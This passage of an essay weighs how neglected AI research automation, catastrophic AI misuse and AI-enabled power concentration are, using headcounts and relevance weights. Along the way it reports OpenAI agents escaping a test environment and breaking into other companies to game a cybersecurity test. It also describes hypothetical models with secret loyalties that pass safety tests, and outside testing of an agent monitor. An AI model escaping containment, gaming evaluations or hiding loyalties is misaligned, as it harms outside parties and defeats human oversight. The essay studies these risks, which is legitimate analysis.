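None of the organisations in the narrow count appears to have given this reason publicly. METR says it chose its focus because people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and because the world needs early evidence of that danger. METR's *AI action plan comment*, a 2025 submission on US policy, distinguished abilities that threaten the public directly, such as helping to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, from abilities that amplify other risks, such as automating AI research. METR asked the government to attend to both.

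Other groups mentioned neglect, but they meant that research automation itself was neglected. Clymer and colleagues wrote that there was little analysis of how its risks arise or how to reduce them. Toner and colleagues held their workshop partly to bring a niche conversation to more people. Neither group argued that misuse already had enough people. The argument that others were already working on misuse therefore looks more like a defence of how the field ended up dividing its time than the reason these organisations chose research automation.

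### How attention grew between 2024 and 2026

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not settle whether a person signing off on thousands of an AI system's changes as a batch would count as approval.

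Clymer and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 20 participants and proposed two thresholds by which companies should have safeguards ready. Their thirteen-person team included researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China. A company reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when AI agents could quickly improve enough to cause a catastrophe, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. They warned that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare. About a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

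Company policies already mentioned the risk by then, though not all of them put it in the same category. Google DeepMind's policy, as Clymer and colleagues quote it, refers to the "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", so an employee working under that policy could count as working on either misuse or research automation.

Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the idea of research automation was widespread among leading AI developers but "almost unheard of" in many other circles. That changed over the following summer. On July 28, employees of companies that build the most advanced models published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI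 researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later 1,386. OpenAI backed it as a company, in a statement included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

More people signed the letter than are in McAleese's count, but signing takes only a minute. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies take the risk seriously, but not that any of them changed jobs. The signatories asked for the kind of tools that people in the narrow count work on, and wrote that the world lacked them.

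In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies could no longer rely on spending more on safety and had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law to that end and announced what Anthropic was already doing.

Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main stated reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lotz (2026), in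 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this wait an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project modelled what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and suspects that this is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time. The shorter wait would have a larger effect because it would recur with every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the speed-up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar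 work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. In McAleese's list, Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff in 2025 and the whole technical field had about 600, so this move by one company adds the equivalent of about a sixth of that field. If each person costs $600,000 a year, the 2023 estimate for an Anthropic employee, 100 people cost $60 million a year.

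Some of the 100 will work on misuse, since safeguards include the filters that stop customers from getting help with weapons. Most of the others will add to the broad count. We can't tell from a 2025 headcount whether alignment is still short of people without knowing how many the companies have added since.

### Would the companies have done this work anyway?

If companies would have hired these people for their own reasons, then a donor who funds the same work, or a volunteer who does it, adds less than it seems. Companies do have reasons to hire them, because customers don't want agents that ignore instructions, and a company whose model weights are stolen loses the product it spent billions of dollars to build. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* predicted in 2020 that the economic incentive to solve such problems would grow as AI systems became more capable.

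OpenAI faced that incentive in July 2026, when its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

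Amodei describes a gentler incentive, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy, but his account is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for a few thousand people.

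Other incentives push the opposite way. Toner and colleagues expect competition to make companies automate research as fast as they can, even if their leaders would prefer not to. The employees who signed the July letter described the same pressure, which discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be reconciled, noting that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not to postpone Anthropic's public share offering. Karpf also notes that outside monitoring has little effect without penalties.

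The timing has added to suspicion about Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that Anthropic published its June report on AI building itself days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. The November essay came less than two weeks after its shares began trading. But delaying a model is unlikely to please new shareholders, and the motive can't be determined from timing alone. More usefully, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check that. The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, because it takes people off the work that keeps Anthropic ahead of its rivals.

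AI companies probably have commercial reasons to fund much of the work in the broad count but little of the work in the narrow one. A company benefits from agents that follow instructions, monitors that catch the ones that don't, and secure model weights. It benefits much less from outsiders who can contradict its risk report, or from tools that would let a government slow it down. METR depends mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. When METR tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, worked for three weeks and found several new weaknesses. A third tester would have increased the effort by 50 percent, but OpenAI had little commercial reason to pay for one.

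## How much of the existing work on misuse bears on catastrophe?

Most of the work on misuse deals with scams, harassment, ransomware and ordinary disease, and would be much the same if nobody had ever worried about AI helping someone to kill millions. Tens of thousands of people moderate social media, governments employ thousands more against hackers and terrorists, and the world spends over $100 billion a year on disease outbreaks. Comparing these totals with the hundred or so people who measure, forecast or govern research automation therefore overstates how much work addresses catastrophic misuse.

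How much of the existing work on misuse counts depends on what one means by catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* is mainly about weapons of mass destruction, above all engineered pandemics. It says that even the worst cyberattacks would fall far short of causing human extinction unless they gave someone access to nuclear or biological weapons. A reader who would call a month-long national blackout a catastrophe should count much more of the work on cyber defence than one who means extinction. In the estimates below, catastrophe means mass death from any weapon.

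### Weighting people by relevance

Relevance-weighted effort is existing effort counted only to the extent that it bears on the risk in question. To calculate it, we multiply the number of people in each group by the share of their work that is relevant, and add up the results. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented:

| Group | People | Low weight | Counts as | High weight | Counts as |
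|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderators | 40,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 1% | 400 |
| Government officials | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 30% | 600 |
| Specialists | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100% | 500 |
| Total | 42,500 | | 640 | | 1,500 |

The raw count for misuse is 66 times the lower weighted total and 28 times the higher one. If the two problems are again assumed to be equally grave and tractable, with logarithmic returns, the raw count implies that the next person would do 425 times as much good on research automation as on misuse. This uses the narrow count of 100 people working on research automation. With the weighted totals for misuse, the next person would do 6 to 15 times as much good on research automation.

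The broad count of people working on research automation, which includes alignment and control researchers, was about 1,100. With the low weights, misuse has fewer people than that, and the next person does 1.7 times as much good there. With the high weights, the next person does 1.4 times as much good in research automation. People who agree on every headcount could therefore still disagree about which problem is more neglected if they use different weights.

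One way to choose a weight is to imagine that a whole group stops work tomorrow and estimate how much more likely a catastrophe would become. If every content moderator resigned, the internet would become nastier within a day, but someone trying to make a biological weapon would face almost the same obstacles as before. Losing the people who screen orders for synthetic DNA would remove one of those obstacles.

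The smallest weights need to be estimated as carefully as the large ones. Raising the weight on moderators from 0.1 to 1 percent adds 360 people to the total, while raising the weight on specialists from 80 to 100 percent adds only 100.

### Trust-and-safety teams at social media platforms

Trust and safety staff are the largest existing group working on misuse, but their work is the least relevant to catastrophe. TikTok said in 2024 that it had more than 40,000 people working on trust and safety. Such teams take down harassment, scams, child abuse material and videos of violence. They also remove terrorist propaganda, which may occasionally prevent a violent group from gaining a recruit. Little of this hinders someone using an AI model to plan an attack in private.

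Several platforms have cut these teams. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator reported that X, formerly Twitter, had lost about 30 percent of its trust-and-safety staff since Elon Musk bought it. In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk as it shifted work to AI and to other offices. At a weight of 0.1 percent, losing a thousand moderators is equivalent to losing one person who works on catastrophic misuse, so these cuts and the hiring before them did little to change how neglected the problem is.

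### Safeguards teams at AI companies

AI companies' own safeguards teams are much smaller, and their work bears much more directly on catastrophe. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts their work against weapons and cyberattacks into five practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model further to handle dangerous requests safely. Once the model is in use, they monitor how people use it and restrict who can use its riskiest abilities. Before release, they test how much it could help an attacker, and they use the results to help set the terms of release and design the other safeguards.

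No leading company appears to publish how many people do this work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) names 15 researchers as examples of those working on the filters and monitors that surround a model in use. The total must be larger, since many of the engineers and investigators who run these systems publish nothing. Any figure from 2025 is also out of date, because Anthropic has since moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, some of them to safeguards. A plausible guess is a few hundred people across the industry.

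Safeguards staff spend part of their time on fraud, spam and abusive images, as they would at a social media platform. Nearly all the work of those who build filters against biological weapons can fairly be counted as bearing on catastrophe, but half might be a better estimate for a whole safeguards department.

Work on misuse has produced some evidence about who is trying to misuse AI. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company found and disrupted them between December and August. In two cases, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Such experiments can also help prepare for a pandemic, so it is hard to tell what the researchers intended.

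David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found the report encouraging. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he points out that Anthropic caught the attempts, stopped them and used them to strengthen its defences, and he concludes that the risks are manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards. But a list of caught attempts can't show how many a company missed. Anthropic's own conclusion was less reassuring, since it linked some of this research to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls".

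Filters on general-purpose models also don't cover the specialised models that biologists use, which are trained on biological data. Bettelheim and Owens describe a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release such models without basic safety checks. Steph Guerra, who led a study of AI and biological weapons at the research organisation RAND, worries most about open tools and data, including those from universities. She told Owens that drug companies already restrict access to much of theirs (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). University laboratories that release models for free seldom have a safeguards team, so we can learn little about this part of the problem by counting company staff.

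### Government bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how well their safeguards work. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, twice the number in McAleese's count of the field. When the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute that February, ministers emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse. But the institute also studies how people might lose control of AI systems, so some of its staff belong in the count for research automation. Perhaps half of its work bears on catastrophic misuse.

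Its American counterpart is in much worse shape. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise money for it. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the director resigned less than a month later, after three months in office, and that the head of the centre's parent agency became acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and reports that by November it still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had its staff reporting to the White House.

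The centre's failure to publish probably does more harm than its small headcount. Companies have a reason to test or report too little, since finding a danger means delay and extra work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) suggests putting more trust in outside testers and names CAISI as one. In the United States, companies consult the government about these risks voluntarily, so when the centre publishes nothing, the public has little to check the companies' results against.

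Police forces, intelligence services and cyber defence agencies employ far more people, but they don't publish how many deal with AI. CISA, the American agency that helps hospitals, utilities and local governments protect their computers, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, or roughly 1,000 people. Its work bears on AI misuse because repairing a hospital's software makes it safer from every attacker, with or without AI. Only the part that protects water, power, hospitals and dangerous laboratories bears on mass death, so a weight of 10 to 30 percent for officials is reasonable. At those weights, CISA's losses count as 100 to 300 people, which is more than the British institute's whole technical staff at a weight of one half.

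### Biosecurity organisations

Biosecurity has far more money than the other groups, but estimates of how much of that money is relevant differ by a factor of a hundred. 80,000 Hours puts the world's spending on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks at about $130 billion in 2024, with nearly all of it from governments and about $1 billion from philanthropy. US spending on biodefence has grown from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*.

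Most of the $130 billion would not help against a new engineered virus. Some of it pays for vaccines against known diseases, and some for protection against anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Todd believes spending aimed at worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion a year, based on a relevance-weighted estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion by Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert. That estimate implies an average relevance weight of about 1 to 8 percent across the $130 billion.

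Todd estimates that spending on the measures that seem most effective in the worst cases is even lower, probably under $100 million, or less than 0.1% of the total. He notes that some of the biggest recent progress came from work on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Few people in conventional biosecurity were doing similar work.

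Any estimate of how neglected misuse is depends mostly on these sums. If we assume that a year of one person's work costs $200,000, then $100 million would pay for 500 people for a year, $1 billion for 5,000 and $10 billion for 50,000. If we add a few hundred people at AI companies and in government, misuse has somewhat fewer people than the broad count of research automation at the lowest figure, and almost five times as many at the middle one. These are not real headcounts, because much of the money buys vaccines and equipment. But even the lowest is several times the narrow count of research automation specialists, so someone using that count can still fairly call research automation more neglected.

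Deterrence is one argument for the more generous weights. According to Owens, the RAND study, which proposes nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. Someone who expects a city to detect an outbreak in days and contain it has less reason to start one. If that is right, ordinary hospitals and disease surveillance deserve more weight than their direct use against an engineered virus would justify. But deterrence works poorly on people who don't much care whether they succeed, and these include some of the attackers that biosecurity experts fear most.

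Todd's ranking shows that problems can rank almost equally despite a large difference in funding. His upper estimates of annual funding are $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion for AI alignment and control. With logarithmic returns, that difference alone would make an extra dollar ten times as valuable on AI. Yet he ranks engineered pandemics, loss of control over AI, and the danger that a few people use AI to seize power as nearly tied. One likely reason is that he finds pandemics unusually solvable. Laboratories could read the genetic material in waste water and flag anything that is growing exponentially, even a virus nobody has seen before. Governments could stockpile better masks, and ultraviolet lamps could clean the air in buildings. Someone with a background in engineering or logistics could start on any of these without first answering a theoretical question, which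 is less clearly true of AI alignment.

The funding is also less secure than it looks from the totals. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Todd counts these vaccines among the main defences against a new virus, because manufacturers can adapt them quickly. The projects were worth at least five times what the world probably spends in a year on the most effective measures, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the contracts ran over several years.

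International bodies have few resources and little power to prevent the development of biological weapons. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, report that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has four staff and $2.2 million a year. An average American McDonald's takes in nearly twice that. The treaty has no means of inspection or enforcement, and the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of scientists for two decades after signing it.

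Scharfman and Strahle believe that the measures needed against engineered pandemics are known but that the teams to put them in place do not exist. They write for BlueDot Impact, which trains people for this work and funds new projects, so they have an interest in concluding that the field needs newcomers. But their complaint fits Todd's figures, which show a lot of spending and little well-aimed work. They also expect large new donations. If the money arrives before the people do, skilled newcomers will be especially valuable.

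GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that researchers working on AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate attacks and should pay more attention to accidents. AI lets more people attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories with no training in handling dangerous material. Many precautions against accidents also reduce the risk of misuse. A laboratory that keeps track of its samples, for example, is less likely to lose one or have one stolen. Counting only the people who work on deliberate misuse therefore leaves out some whose work makes misuse harder.

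### Which risks the laws name

The laws on advanced AI specifically name weapons, but they cover research automation mostly by implication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model could cause one by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An attack in which a hacker closely directed the model throughout, the most familiar kind of misuse, would seem to fall outside this definition.

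SB 53 also requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk. Of the law's requirements, these matter most for research automation, because the public may never see the models that do the research. But they cover only the incidents that the law defines. If a company's models doubled the speed of its research without making such an incident more likely, the company would not have to report the change under SB 53.

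New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it covers much the same dangers. But companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days California allows.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to naming research automation. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as one way people could lose control. But signing is voluntary, and the law behind the code applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

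None of the three sets a limit on how fast AI may take over AI research. Amodei proposed such a limit in November 2026 as one of five principles for legislation. People who call research automation neglected therefore have a good case on legal coverage. But a law that requires companies to publish a plan against biological misuse will prevent little if nobody can tell whether the plan works.

### How well do tests and safeguards work?

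Researchers disagree about how much the companies' tests reveal. Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about biological risk by June 2025. Four, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently published nothing on whether they tested for it. Among the others, automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most of the public question sets. On the hardest, which covers problems in virology laboratories, expert virologists with internet access had scored 22 percent in their own specialities.

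Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is reassuring but a high one is hard to interpret, because making a weapon also takes manual skill and equipment, which a written test can't measure. Other tests were described too poorly for readers to make sense of them. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who had only the internet scored 25 percent, and the company set its threshold for serious concern at five times that baseline. That is 125 percent, which nobody could have reached if the scale stopped at 100. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

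They called for trials in real laboratories, and Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core series, compared with 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

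This is better evidence than any written test, but the models dated from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Scharfman and Strahle write that models now outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70 percent thought that AI had already made it meaningfully more likely that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would make it so within two to three years. A few weeks earlier, Guerra judged that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Another trial with current models would help settle how serious misuse is, which matters as much to the comparison as how many people work on it.

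Safeguards are uneven. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured the cost of finding a general way around each model's protections. Some held up well, while others gave way quickly and cheaply, and the results differed by company and by type of danger. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the total number of safeguards staff is a poor guide to how safe the public is. If one of five equally capable models has weak protections, adding five people at the company that makes it could do far more to stop a determined attacker than adding fifty at the company with the best protections.

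Outsiders also struggle to find out which protections are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence on how well safeguards work across AI's many real uses is limited, and that companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. In June 2026, GovAI proposed a common standard for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse because no agreed method existed.

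Anthropic published more about its biological tests than any other company in Ho and Berg's review. Even so, in November 2026 Amodei wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

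The pause keeps new models from the general public until the filters are ready, and it has already delayed some launches. It is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, although CyberScoop treats the two as one.

The pause suggests that companies don't have misuse under control. Anthropic could afford to hire almost anyone, and its filters still didn't keep up with its models. But the pause also gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to fix the filters, since it earns less from a model that it can't release widely. It will put its own engineers on the problem whether or not anyone from the AI safety field helps. A newcomer would probably add more where no product launch depends on the work, for example by testing the biological models that universities give away.

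## Were structural risks more neglected than either?

Someone who chooses research automation over misuse because fewer people work on it should also check whether any other danger from AI has fewer still. At least one does, the danger that AI will put extreme power in a few hands. *Extreme power concentration* (Rose Hadshar, 2025), written for 80,000 Hours, reported that the organization knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent this, and fewer who did so full time. Todd later wrote of tens. The narrow count for research automation was about 100.

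Extreme power concentration means that a few people come to make all the important decisions about the future. A related danger is gradual disempowerment, in which people in general lose influence even though nobody set out to take it from them.

### How a few people could take control

Large undertakings have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade these workers that the work is at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours fears that AI will remove this check, because whoever controls millions of AI workers won't have to persuade them. Automated AI research could also leave one company with much better systems than anyone else. Todd suggests that a six-month lead could suddenly become equivalent to six years.

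The most direct route is a power grab. Small forces have toppled governments before, as in 1967, when 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. But such a force succeeds only if the rest of the army does not intervene. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack the army's robots. Or someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties.

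A secret loyalty could spread through automated research. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the research staff with AI agents, and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model behaves well in safety tests and trains the same loyalty into its successor. Several generations later, the army buys robots that run on one of these models. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours notes that these were basic and easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues expect detection to become very difficult if a company's technology is far ahead of its inspectors'.

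Economic forces could also concentrate power. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies, governments would have more reason to please the companies. In an extreme case, one country could outgrow everyone else. With made-up growth rates of 30 percent a year for that country and 3 percent for the rest of the world, its share of world output would rise from half to 99 percent in about 20 years. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to doubt this scenario, since the leader would have to start with more than half, give up some gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading.

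Most people would want to resist all this, but they might not understand what was happening. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American president proposes to block a merger between two giant AI companies. Government economic models that run on one company's technology predict collapse. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and the advisers argue that the merger serves the national interest. The president's proposal fails. In a forum post about the profile, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar suggests that people who lose the ability to make sense of events will probably lose every later contest too, but reports finding surprisingly little analysis of how this would happen or how to prevent it.

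### How everyone could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

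About 60 percent of America's GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does the work, people lose most of the income they spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want. A government that no longer needs educated workers or willing soldiers has less reason to fund schools or listen to voters. Todd points to states funded by oil or minerals, which typically treat their citizens worse than states funded by income tax. Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep one alive without human followers.

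These losses would reinforce one another. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies enriched by automation could use their money to influence both the state and public opinion. A firm or country that held back would fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain prosperous but decide less and less, and a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. The early signs could be reassuring, since in one simple model wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last.

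The case for gradual disempowerment rests on economic reasoning and historical comparison, so it is hard to test in advance. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this paper and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges that people disagree about how serious the problem is.

### How many people work on this?

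Many more people work on concentrated power in general. Competition authorities review mergers, courts strike down unlawful orders, and journalists and election monitors watch governments. We can weight their work by relevance, as with misuse. Suppose there are 100,000 of them and 40 specialists in AI-enabled power concentration (the first number is invented and the second is a guess at "a few dozen"). With a weight of 0.1 percent, the 100,000 count as 100 people, for a total of 140. With a weight of 1 percent, the total is 1,040. Both totals are higher than the narrow count of 100 for research automation.

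That comparison is inconsistent, however. Anyone who leaves most alignment researchers out of the count for research automation, because they don't work on it specifically, should leave judges out of the count for power concentration for the same reason. Counting only people who work specifically on each problem gives 40 for power concentration and 100 for research automation. If the two problems are equally serious and tractable and returns are logarithmic, the next person would do 2.5 times as much good on power concentration as on research automation.

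The broad count for research automation was about 1,100 people. Power concentration has almost as many with the higher weight and about an eighth as many with the lower weight. Some alignment research would also help detect secret loyalties, and counting it would make power concentration look more crowded.

The right weights will also change as AI improves. The work of judges and principled army officers deserves considerable weight today, because a coup would be much easier if they all resigned. But officers protect a democracy largely because anyone seizing power needs their cooperation. Someone with an army of obedient robots could ignore an officer who refused to fire on a crowd. As armies and civil services automate, the same people will offer less protection, even if none of them leaves.

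Funding was also scarce. As of September 2025, the only public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration that 80,000 Hours knew of was a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately. At $200,000 a person, that programme would pay for 20 people for a year. Nobody seems to have published a separate headcount for gradual disempowerment, which overlaps heavily with power concentration.

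If safety researchers had gone where the fewest people were working, more of them would have chosen power concentration. Defenders of research automation therefore also need to argue that work on power concentration would achieve less than work on automation.

### What researchers publish about AI in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study of neglect by researchers who think too little AI safety research covers products that people already use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities produced from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 of these, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The model also sorted the 1,178 papers into eight categories by title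 and abstract. The researchers divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their shares of its authors.

In a separate keyword search of all the papers, Strauss and colleagues looked for eight areas where deployed AI could do harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and influence on people's behaviour. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers matched. About six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behaviour, including persuasion and flattery, and none dealt with addiction. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company gains little by publishing evidence that its product does harm, and outsiders can't get the data.

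These percentages are a rough guide at best. The study used a keyword search, so a paper that mentions hospitals would count even if it has nothing to do with harm. Only 26 percent of the medical papers were also safety papers. The study also misses work that companies don't publish. It found just four papers on moderation and filtering, although company safeguards teams do this work every day. And it leaves out nonprofits such as Forethought, where some of the main work on power concentration takes place.

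The study's search terms did not include coups, elections, wages or monopoly, so it can't show how neglected power concentration is. It is better evidence that safety research, especially at companies, focuses on models before their release. Such research is poorly suited to finding structural harms, which depend on how millions of people and organisations use AI.

### Does low tractability cancel low crowding?

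Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of Google DeepMind's safety plan because each often needs its own remedy, and often new norms or institutions. Their examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power permanently, and a remedy for one would do almost nothing about the other. They expect better alignment to help carry out the solutions society chooses, but think choosing them may need a wider political debate.

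This is a good reason for a company's engineers to work on something else, but a much weaker one for a constitutional lawyer. If every AI company reasons as DeepMind does, structural risks will stay neglected because they don't suit the people who do most of the safety work. A newcomer with different skills should look for that kind of neglect. But structural risks also need separate remedies, so a field of forty people working on ten remedies would average only four people on each.

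80,000 Hours is more torn. It ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to work on something else for now and keep it in mind. So few people have tried anything that nobody knows what works, and there are few jobs in the area. Badly planned efforts could also backfire. A detailed account of how a small group could take over might give such a group ideas. If everyone suspects everyone else of planning to seize power, some may try to do it first. Closer government control of AI companies might stop a chief executive from seizing power but make it easier for a president to do so. 80,000 Hours still thinks this work is probably the best option for people who are well placed to do it.

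With logarithmic returns, power concentration's 2.5-to-1 advantage over research automation disappears if it is 2.5 times less tractable. Nobody can measure tractability that finely, and Kwa's range for typical problems allows much larger differences. Low tractability is less likely to cancel power concentration's 25-to-1 advantage over alignment and control as a whole, where about 1,000 people work. With 40 people working on power concentration, returns may also still be rising.

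The risk of backfiring is a bigger complication, because a logarithmic curve leaves out any harm from extra effort. Suppose that two projects in three do good and the third does as much harm as one of them does good. The average benefit is then a third of what it would be if every project helped, which more than cancels an advantage of 2.5 to 1. But someone whose projects help nine times out of ten keeps 80 percent of the benefit, and would still do twice as much good as they would on research automation. The numbers are invented, but they show how 80,000 Hours can turn most people away and urge a few to start without contradicting itself.

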